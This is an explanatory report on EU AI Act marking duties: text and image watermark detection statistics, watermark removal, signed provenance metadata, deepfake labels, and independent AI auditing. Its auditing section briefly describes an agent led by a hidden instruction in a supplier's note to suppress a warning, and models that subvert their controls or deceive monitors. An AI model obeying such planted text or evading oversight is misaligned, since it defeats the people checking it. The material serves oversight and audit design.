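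- z₁₋α and z₁₋β are the points on the standard bell curve that have a share 1−α or 1−β of the curve below them.
- ε is the average amount by which a marked token's score exceeds 0.5, before any editing.
- δ is the share of tokens that someone has since replaced with others.
- h is the number of preceding tokens that go into each seed.

Suppose that a provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent (α = .01) and wants to miss no more than 5 percent of marked texts (β = .05). The two points on the bell curve are then about 2.33 and 1.64, and the square of their sum is about 15.8. Suppose also that h is 4, as in SynthID-Text, and that ε is .095, roughly the value for a model that keeps choosing between two words at odds of three to one. With no editing, n is 15.8 divided by 4 × .095², or about 440 tokens. This is around 330 words, more than twice the length at which the duty to watermark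 begins.

Suppose an editor replaces one token in ten. Each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so a single replacement can spoil five scores. The chance that all five tokens are untouched is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the average excess over 0.5 shrinks to 59 percent of its original value. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of that excess, so it nearly triples, to about 1,250 tokens.

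The formula gives the following lengths for this text and for more predictable text, where ε is only .047:

| Tokens replaced | Tokens needed, ε = .095 | Tokens needed, ε = .047 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 1,780 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 5,120 |
| 20% | 4,070 | 16,600 |

The detector cannot distinguish the surviving scores from the spoiled ones, which add noise to the average. A provider that overlooks this noise might assume that if 59 percent of the scores survive, the detector has 59 percent as much evidence, and so overstate the watermark's robustness. For a text of 4,000 tokens, it would calculate that the watermark tolerates the replacement of 36 percent of tokens, when the real limit is about 20 percent. An authority can check a robustness claim for this error by replacing tokens at the stated rate and running the detector.

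Delbianco and colleagues tested their formula in a simulation, and it predicted the results closely. The simulated watermark used one tournament round, whereas Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. The simulated text was a series of random draws with none of the structure of real language. The formula also assumes that the editor replaces tokens independently of one another and keeps the text the same length. It does not cover insertions, deletions, paraphrase or translation.

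Tests on real models suggest that 440 tokens is optimistic. With ε at .095, the formula predicts that a detector will find about 64 percent of unedited marked texts at 200 tokens and 93 percent at 400, but Nemecek and colleagues found 39 percent and under 60 percent. Token choices in their models were probably more constrained than the simulation assumes, at least on some of the questions, and a few hundred extra tokens help little if the answer was nearly fixed from the start.

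### Supported, not supported or inconclusive

Delbianco and colleagues also explain how to decide when a result is inconclusive. The detector's operator collects texts whose origin its records confirm, some with the watermark and some without. These texts should match the disputed text in language, length and amount of editing. The operator then compares the disputed text's score with the scores of both groups.

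| Score of the disputed text | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unusually high for unmarked text, normal for marked text | Watermark supported |
| Unusually low for marked text, normal for unmarked text | Watermark not supported |
| Normal for both | Inconclusive |
| Unusual for both | Inconclusive, and the operator should look for a cause, such as a change of model version |

The operator decides what counts as unusual for each group separately. In the simulation, Delbianco and colleagues allowed a 1 percent chance of attributing a watermark to a text without one and a 10 percent chance of ruling out a watermark that was there. They consider the first error worse, which seems right if the result could lead to someone losing a degree or a job. A 1 percent limit requires at least 99 unmarked comparison texts for each combination of language, length and editing, so the limits a provider can honestly state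 depend on how many texts it has collected.

With one token in ten replaced, only 24 percent of the simulated marked texts received the verdict "supported" at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, 90 percent were "supported". Google's public detector for SynthID-Text can also return an inconclusive result, "uncertain".

The method fails when the comparison texts have been edited less than the text being tested. When Delbianco and colleagues replaced 15 percent of the tokens in marked texts but compared them with unedited ones, the detector wrongly returned "not supported" for between 80 and 99.8 percent of them. They propose stating how much editing the comparison covers and calling any text outside that range inconclusive. This works in a test, where the tester knows what was edited, but with an anonymous letter or a student's essay, the operator can only guess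 how many words were changed after the model wrote them. A confident "not supported" therefore deserves little weight in such cases.

### Deliberate removal

The calculations above cover ordinary editing, not deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark. Mathematics limits what any provider can promise about such attempts.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without making the text significantly worse. It proves that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can judge how good a response is and can produce variations on it that are, often enough, just as good. The attacker does not need to have the key or know which watermarking method the provider used.

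This is because most prompts have many good answers. A detector that rarely flags human writing has to treat most of those answers as unmarked, so almost any marked answer has unmarked alternatives of the same quality. The attacker only needs to produce one of these alternatives, which need not preserve the original meaning sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

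Text watermarks can still be useful, because the theorem concerns determined attackers, and many people who use AI text have no reason to hide it or won't go to the trouble. A watermark that survives copying and light editing can help developers keep AI output out of their training data, and it makes mass-produced misinformation somewhat more expensive. In August 2026, some Claude users complained that the watermark was trivial to remove, and others that it was impossible to escape. The evidence Nemecek and colleagues reviewed contradicts both complaints. Light editing generally leaves enough of the signal to detect in a long passage, while a complete rewrite does not.

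Evasion affects what a survey of watermarks can show. If researchers ran a detector over the posts of a propaganda campaign and found few watermarks, they would learn little about how much of the campaign a machine wrote, because the propagandists had good reason to avoid detection.

### What a result says about the author

A detected watermark means that a particular provider's model probably chose many of the words. A person may still have come up with the ideas and written the first draft. If a Polish scientist writes a paper in Polish and asks Claude for an English version, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries the watermark throughout. If she writes in English and asks only for grammar corrections, Claude may change too few words for a detector to find the watermark, even though the two papers could contain equal amounts of her own work.

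Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release written by a person could carry an AI signature after Claude had tidied or translated it. Detecting that signature would not technically be a false positive, because the watermark is present, but an editor who rejected the release as machine-written would still be mistaken.

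Existing error rates are of little use for judging human writing that a model has edited. A false-positive rate covers texts with no watermark at all, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published figures for edited text. Such text is the most likely to cause a dispute, and people who write in a second language may produce a lot of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether detection works equally well in all languages. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages that found uneven detection. No provider has published such figures for its own product.

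There is also a small chance that the watermark is forged. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing, in which someone imitates a provider's watermark on other text, among the method's known weaknesses.

Even when every text is either fully marked or fully unmarked, a positive result does not by itself give the probability that a text is marked. At 200 tokens, the detector's measured rates are 39 percent of marked texts flagged and 1 percent of unmarked texts wrongly flagged. If half of 1,000 texts carry the watermark, the detector will flag about 195 of those and about five others, so nearly 98 percent of its positives are correct. If only ten of the 1,000 carry it, the detector will flag about four of them and about ten others, so most of its positives are wrong. Anthropic writes that its key lets one assign a probability that Claude generated a text, but turning the score into that probability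 requires assuming how common Claude's text is among the texts in question. Delbianco and colleagues would rightly forbid detector reports from giving any figure as "the probability that AI wrote this".

A negative result is even weaker evidence. In the example where half the texts carry the watermark, the detector labels 800 texts as unmarked, but 305 of them carry it. Text from an open model that someone runs at home may never have had a watermark. A negative result therefore cannot show that a student did not use AI or that a news site employs human writers.

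### What outsiders still cannot check

Nemecek and colleagues sort claims about deployed watermarks by what it would take to settle them. Very few can be settled with public tools alone. One is Anthropic's claim that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can check this by inspecting the text and token counts, and the claim has held up so far.

Without the key, it is hard to establish even that a deployed model has a watermark. Earlier researchers built a test that worked on models they had watermarked themselves with SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) took Claude as the first real case, since Anthropic had announced a watermark but disclosed none of its settings. Two redesigned tests passed a control on a local model but failed it on a deployed one. An outsider who reports that a commercial model is or isn't watermarked therefore needs to show that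 the test works on closely related commercial models as well as in the laboratory.

Outsiders need the provider's help to verify claims about quality and robustness. Anthropic says that the watermark has no practical effect on Claude's writing. The results on Gemma and Llama make this plausible but do not prove it, because Claude is a different model and Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark. It also has not disclosed how predictable a word must be for the software to leave it alone, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Claude's output carries a usable signal. Researchers with access to the private preview could now measure how the detector handles edited human writing. How much they learn will depend on whether the detector gives them a score or only a verdict.

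Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key can identify a user or organisation, which is the most important claim for privacy and the hardest to check. The published SynthID-Text method carries no identifying information. But a provider could give each customer a different key and later trace a text by trying the keys until one matched. The text would contain no hidden message and would look the same to everyone else. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside experiment can distinguish this arrangement from one with a single shared key. Neither Anthropic, by releasing samples, nor a suspicious user can therefore prove which arrangement is in use.

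They propose five remedies. Providers would release pairs of outputs from the deployed model, with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports scores. They would also disclose their settings, including how much output of each type goes unmarked. Accredited auditors would examine how providers manage their keys, and people could dispute an attribution without relying on the provider alone. A shared test protocol would report results by language and type of content, and a common interface would let people query different providers' detectors.

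Providers could act on the first two immediately, and producing the matched outputs would take little effort because it requires only a change of setting. The scored detector needs more care because, as the marking code notes, uncontrolled access to a detector can compromise the watermark's security. It may therefore be wiser to give scores only to accredited testers, an option that Nemecek and colleagues also mention.

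The claim that the key audit has to wait for a new institution may be too pessimistic. The AI Office supervises Claude. If it regards key management as part of checking compliance with the marking duty, it could use its existing powers to send an independent expert to find out how many keys Anthropic uses and whether any belongs to a single customer.

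## Marking and labelling images, audio and video

A picture has millions of pixels in which to hide a watermark, so it is easier to mark than text. Outsiders can also check more of the marking, because the code of practice requires signatories to let anyone use the detectors for pictures that the public may see.

Suppose a charity in Ghent uses a commercial image generator in December 2026 to make a photorealistic picture of a flooded street. The charity puts the picture in a fundraising appeal on its website and posts it on a social network, where a reader sees it on a phone. The company behind the generator is the provider, and the charity is the deployer.

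### In the generator: the watermark

Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes several ways to watermark these pictures. Tree-Ring hides a circular pattern in the starting noise, and its detector works backwards from the finished picture to recover the noise and look for the pattern. Stable Signature adjusts the last stage of the model so that every picture contains the same hidden signature. A provider can also leave the model unchanged and make tiny changes to the finished pixels.

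An auditor can test any of these with a user account and the provider's detector. She generates 1,000 pictures, all of which should carry the watermark, and counts how many the detector finds. She then submits 1,000 photographs taken before the generator existed and counts the false alarms. This gives her both error rates without the provider's help, which is rarely possible with text. Signatories of the code must give independent researchers free access to the detector with no limit on requests, so she can make the samples as large as she needs.

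### In the file: signed metadata

When the charity saves the picture, the provider's software attaches metadata stating that AI generated it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software signs the record in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture.
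2. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, together with the statement about the picture's origin.
3. It signs the manifest with the provider's private key and attaches a certificate, in which another organisation vouches that the matching public key belongs to the provider.

To check the signature, a verification tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature, then follows the certificate back to an organisation on its trust list. If any of these checks fails, the tool rejects the record.

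A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed a record for this exact picture and that nobody has changed either since, but not that the record is true. If someone displays a fake on a monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures, the camera's signature will be valid. The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva include in their threat model an insider who compromises a signing key for less than $50,000. The code accepts that a provider may be unable to protect the key when its software runs on the user's computer, so a signature made there deserves less trust.

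According to Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories to the code need only record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, then sign and time-stamp that statement. The code encourages them to name the AI system and describe what it changed, but does not require this.

Signed metadata is the easiest marking to audit, because anyone can run a public verification tool on a downloaded file. Signatories must also do their best to preserve metadata markings on files that users upload for editing. An auditor can test this by taking a signed picture from one generator, using another company's generator to alter the sky, and checking whether the original marking is still there.

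### Why the code requires two layers

Metadata can identify AI-generated content with near certainty while it remains attached, but a screenshot can remove it. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but its detection is statistical and can be wrong. The code therefore requires both for images, audio, video, and text inside a file format such as PDF. The exceptions are free-form text and some closed products, such as a car's navigation system, whose output cannot leave the device.

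An auditor can also use each layer to interpret the other. If the signature on a picture is valid, nobody has altered the picture since the provider signed it. Later editing therefore can't explain a missing watermark, so either the provider failed to embed it or the detector missed it. If a picture has passed through a social network, one would expect it to keep its watermark but lose its metadata. If both are missing, the picture may be a photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't mark its images, or a marked picture whose marks someone has removed.

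A provider with only one layer may still be complying with the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow a single technique if the marking and detection together meet the Act's four criteria. Even a signatory to the code may eventually use one layer if it can prove, on recognised benchmarks, that the layer performs at least as well as two. An auditor who finds one layer therefore has to check whether the provider signed the code and, if not, how well its technique works.

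### Reliability and robustness tests

The code distinguishes reliability, which concerns unaltered content, from robustness, which concerns altered content. For reliability, signatories measure how accurately the detector identifies their marked content and how this varies with the content's size, length and subject. The test set must include content from other sources, which may be other AI systems, and must exclude, as far as possible, anything the provider used to develop its own system.

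Robustness tests repeat the same measurements after three kinds of ordinary processing:

- changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, added noise or a new file format
- changes that move things around, such as cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture, or shifting the pitch of a recording
- a trip outside the computer, such as printing and scanning a picture, filming a screen, or playing a recording aloud and recording it again.

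Detection must also work after local edits, such as blurring faces for privacy. Signatories then test the watermark against deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove it or copy it onto other content. Someone could use a copied watermark to dismiss a genuine photograph of a crime as AI-generated.

The code sets no pass marks, but Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that, after six standard alterations, a detector should still find at least 70 percent of marked items and wrongly flag no more than one unmarked item in 10,000. The strict limit on false alarms makes sense for images. If a platform scanned 100 million genuine photographs a day, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag a million of them, while one that met the proposed limit would flag at most about 10,000.

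Watermarks are harder to protect against determined attackers. The same paper cites published attacks that, with moderate resources, push detection of the leading image watermarks below 50 percent. A provider that reports results only for accidental damage, such as compression and cropping, has not shown that its watermark survives these attacks.

### On the charity's website: the visible label

The picture of the flooded street is probably a deepfake even if no such street exists, because the European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include places and events that could plausibly exist. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it could not mislead anyone. An advertisement that shows a real car against an AI-generated landscape usually isn't one either, but a picture that makes a product look better than it is can be. The charity's picture can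 be a deepfake even if the charity does not intend to deceive anyone.

The charity must therefore label the picture. If the charity follows the code, the label shows "AI" in capitals, and readers can notice it at once without clicking on anything. The code offers free EU icons, including ones that read "AI generated" and "AI modified". In user tests across several member states, icons with a word such as "generated" or "modified" were clearer than those without. The label belongs in the picture itself or in an overlay that appears to be on it.

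A deepfake video needs the label at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late and share clips. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken notice at the start. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a lighter disclosure, such as a line in the credits or on an exhibition ticket, but a work that both informs and entertains needs the full label.

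To measure how many deepfakes carry a label, auditors first have to decide which pictures are deepfakes. That depends partly on the expected audience, since a picture that fools no adult may fool a child. Auditors also have to establish that the publisher acted in a professional capacity, which may be unclear if the account is anonymous. Finally, they have to check that the picture dates from 2 August 2026 or later, because older deepfakes do not need labels. The time-stamp in the metadata would show the date, if it is still there.

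### On the social network: stripping and display

The social network only distributes the picture, so it is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve markings and labels, but the AI Act does not require them to. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce the risks they create.

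*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The charity's picture may then reach the reader with its watermark but no signed record. A label inside the picture would also survive, but an overlay on the charity's website would not appear on the social network.

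An auditor can measure the platform's effect directly by using a test account to post a picture that carries both metadata and a watermark. She downloads the copy that a second account sees, checks both copies for the two marks, and notes whether the platform displays a label. Posting genuine photographs in the same way shows how often the platform labels them by mistake.

Neither the platform nor the provider has broken the AI Act if a picture loses its metadata when uploaded. A lost watermark is more serious for the provider, because under the code watermarks should survive compression as far as technically feasible. One upload proves little, but if most pictures uploaded to a major platform lose their watermark, the provider's claim that it is robust is doubtful.

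### On the reader's phone: finding the right detector

A reader sees an unlabelled picture of a flooded street and wonders whether it is real. If the picture's metadata has survived, any tool that reads the metadata standard can check it. If only the watermark is left, she needs the detector of the company that made the picture, but she doesn't know which company that was.

Trying every detector in turn is slow and produces false alarms. If 20 companies each run a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and their errors are independent, a genuine photograph has an 18 percent chance of being flagged by at least one. Interoperability therefore affects accuracy as well as convenience.

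Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- **A common access method.** Every detector accepts requests in the same standard format, so one tool can pass the picture to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers.
- **A signpost.** The picture carries an extra mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of companies runs one detector for all their watermarks, and any other signatory can join.
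- **An equivalent.** The company uses some other solution that makes detectors work together comparably well.

A signpost avoids most of the accumulated false alarms because it directs the reader to a single detector. But an editor or attacker may destroy the signpost and leave the watermark intact, and the reader then won't know which detector to run. A shared detector can set its threshold for all the watermarks together, but it covers only the companies that join. With a common access method, the risk of false alarms depends largely on how many detectors receive each request.

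Because companies may choose different solutions, an auditor could find in February 2027 that every signatory has met the deadline but that a reader still needs several tools to check a picture. A better test than counting solutions would be to give people pictures from many generators, without metadata, and measure how often and how quickly they reach the right answer.

### Public-interest text and the editorial exemption

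Suppose the charity also publishes an AI-written article about flood protection. AI-written articles on public health, politics, the environment and similar subjects need a label at the top unless they qualify for the exemption for text under human review or editorial control. The duty also covers an AI-generated summary of a newspaper's report on a town council, and a weather service's AI-generated storm warning. It does not cover novels, ordinary product descriptions or a summary that a chatbot gives to one user.

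An outsider can check who holds editorial responsibility, because the Commission expects that person's or organisation's contact details to be easy to find. The review or editorial control must include checking the facts, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change afterwards. Readers cannot tell from the text whether anyone checked the facts or whether an AI system later made such a change.

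A watermark detector can provide evidence that a model chose the words, but it can't establish whether the exemption applies, because the exemption covers text that a model wrote and a person then checked.

Even an authority that can demand documents may learn little about whether publishers follow their own review policies. Under the code, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must describe their review process and the staff assigned to it, but they do not have to document the review of any particular article.

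Auditors have only indirect evidence. If a site has two editors and publishes 400 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day, the editors have less than two and a half minutes for each article, too little to check the facts. Invented quotations or sources would also suggest that nobody reviewed the article. But careful editors miss errors too, and a site that publishes five articles a day could skip the review without leaving such evidence.

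Press freedom and the protection of sources are among the good reasons not to make newsrooms open their files. But a log of who approved each article and when would not reveal sources, and it would let an authority check whether an AI system changed the text after approval. The code allows publishers to record details of the review but does not require them to.

### Two cases where marking after the fact fails

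*Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some systems, no mark added to the finished output can satisfy Article 50. The argument is based on two kinds of system and was published in March, before the Commission issued its guidelines in July.

Some generative AI systems produce synthetic data for training other AI models. A company might generate 100,000 street scenes to train a delivery robot's vision system. If every synthetic picture carries the same watermark, the vision system may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the street, but removing the watermark before training leaves the data without the required marking. Schmitt and colleagues suggest offering two versions, one with a visible mark for people and one from which the marks can be removed for training.

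Schmitt and colleagues assume that Article 50 requires providers to add both a machine-readable mark and one that people can see, but the Commission's guidelines limit the provider's marking duty to machine-readable marks. The guidelines also exclude output that passes only between machines and is never seen by a person. That passage does not mention training data, but images that go straight from a generator into a training run seem to fit the description. Datasets that people browse, buy or publish probably do not, so the problem remains for them, because a model may still detect a watermark that people cannot see. Schmitt and colleagues report no experiment that measures how much this harms training.

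The other kind of system checks facts. It retrieves evidence about a claim, decides whether the claim is true and writes an explanation, which a journalist then edits for publication. Schmitt and colleagues argue that the system does more than assist with editing, so its output needs a marking. The guidelines support this, since they require a marking even for an AI-generated summary. However, the journalist's rewriting may destroy the watermark, and existing metadata formats cannot describe a text in which human and machine sentences alternate.

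Here too the Commission asks for less than Schmitt and colleagues feared. Providers must mark what their system produces as robustly as is technically feasible, but they do not have to keep a full record of a text's origin and later changes. The published article does not need a label either if the journalist has checked the substance and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. It can lawfully reach readers with no watermark or label, even though a machine decided which claims were true.

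The guidelines thus remove most of the legal contradiction, unless the Court of Justice, which has the final word on the Act, rules otherwise. The practical objection remains, because readers of the fact-check cannot find out what the machine contributed, and a better watermark would not show it. The newspaper would have to record what people and software each contributed as they worked, which is what Schmitt and colleagues mean by treating transparency as part of a system's architecture.

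### What a field audit found before the duties applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators to see how many marked their output. They took 10 from companies that run their own models, 30 from the top results in Apple's App Store and Google Search, and 10 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the files' metadata, ran the public C2PA tool and two watermark detectors, and read the companies' documentation.

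| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable marking | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Company uses another's model and names it | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Company uses a model it does not name | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

The 38 percent overstates how many generators would meet today's code. It includes five that marked only some of their pictures. Twelve generators used metadata, five of them with the C2PA standard, and eight generators used a watermark. Only Google's Gemini had both metadata and a watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues do not list it among the users of C2PA, so they found no generator that combined C2PA's signed metadata with a watermark.

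The figure could also be too low, because the researchers would have missed any watermark that a company neither disclosed nor provided a detector for. Two pictures are also weak evidence that a generator marks its output consistently, since one that marks 80 percent of its output has a 64 percent chance of marking both.

The 8 percent for visible labels is the share of generators that labelled pictures for their users. It does not measure how many publishers label their deepfakes. Five other generators added a label only if the user chose it or had not paid for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the companies running the generators as deployers, but under the Commission's guidelines the deployer of the flood picture is the charity. The code only encourages generators to offer a labelling function.

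All these results predate the duties, so they are a baseline, not a rate of violations. Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has applied to older generators as well as new ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so other researchers could repeat the test. They would need hundreds of pictures from each generator and should include pictures made through the interfaces that other companies build on. In the original audit, many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs produced pictures with no detectable watermark, even though both companies provide watermarking for some of their models.

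Enforcement may prove slower than measurement, since only three of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face came from companies based in the EU.

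## Who the independent auditors are and on what terms they work

Rijsbosch and colleagues could test image generators without anyone's permission, but an auditor who wants to check a provider's safety tests usually needs the provider to agree. The provider can set terms, which affect what the auditor finds and how much of it the public can read.

Few organisations do this work. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Apollo Research studies whether models work against the people who are supposed to control them, while Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for understanding how models behave and what happens inside them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments as of the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. Evaluations typically took place under confidential contracts, and providers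 sometimes did not name their evaluators.

### What independence consists of

People use "independent" and "third-party" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues don't count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some distance from the product teams.

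Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor whose fee depends on a good result is compromised, and even one with a fixed fee may want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could find it hard to keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues want the field to stop relying on audited companies to pay their auditors, and they called for progress by the end of 2026.

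The choice of questions matters as much as the fee. An auditor can correctly report that a company's main chatbot is well controlled without examining a riskier model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to be able to widen the inquiry if they find reason to.

Control over the report is harder to settle. A company needs a chance to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but it can use that chance to soften or delay bad news. Brundage and colleagues suggest including the company's objections and the auditor's response in the final report. The public might get a redacted version while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, reads the full one.

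Finally, an auditor can be free of all these pressures and still depend on the provider's technology. It may read logs the provider could have edited, or analyse them with the provider's model.

### How two outside audits can differ

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence instead of declaring it. Their protocol is for AI agents and for audits in which the auditor also uses AI, and it grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

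| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that nobody can later alter undetected |
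| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, or checks that anyone can rerun | Records from secure hardware that also guards against fabrication at the outset |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved good result.

Suppose a company is considering two firms to audit an AI agent that checks invoices. Both are outside firms that the company would pay, so both get a 2 for control. The first would examine tamper-evident records (2), but with an AI from the same model family as the agent (0). The second would take its evidence from secure hardware (3) and examine it with another vendor's model and a fixed rule-checking program (3). Both firms are independent by the usual definition, but the first audit gets an overall grade of 0 and the second a 2.

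Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what this could mean for one kind of fault, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning. They assume that when the agent misses such a fault, an auditor from the same model family will miss it for the same reason nine times in ten. The first firm's AI then catches 9.9 percent of the faults the agent missed. If the firm reports nine-tenths of what it catches, 8.9 percent of the missed faults come to light. For the second firm, they assume that only 5 percent of misses have a shared cause, and 77.3 percent come to light. An internal team using the second firm's technology would expose 51.6 percent, far more than the first outside firm.

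These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. Under a more cautious assumption about the second firm's tools, its figure falls to 45.8 percent. The calculation also ignores anything the human auditors would find by themselves, so it underrates a firm with good auditors. An experiment cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander gives the underlying idea some support. In it, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two would have. Those judges were scoring AI output, so the result may not apply to audits.

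The scales don't cover who chose the questions or who can edit the report, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". They rate notified bodies 3 for control, but a 2 seems closer to their own definition because the provider chooses and pays its notified body.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

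| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
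| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would need level 3 to state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

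The rules on independence also become stricter with each level. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, a range of clients for each auditor, and published terms of engagement. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

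Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which stand to get more work if companies follow this advice. A company may reasonably want someone without that interest to check the levels, though the interest is no reason to dismiss them.

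The higher levels also examine how a company works, as well as what its model does. Kim and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from accounting, in which an audit checks a company's claims, while assurance also examines and helps improve the processes behind those claims. They tried their own assurance process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support. Helping a client improve is useful, but it can leave the assessor judging its own advice, which is why Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

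### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two of the leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

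*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can insist on redactions, only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic says other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

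OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects for the team: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in models used inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

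| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Comment on the limits | METR can say whether a redaction is justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

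"Confidential information" could cover most of what an assessor sees inside a company, so the redaction terms may be the largest difference. Apollo Research's right to describe its working conditions matters for the same reason. If OpenAI refuses access to something important, Apollo can at least tell readers that its findings are incomplete.

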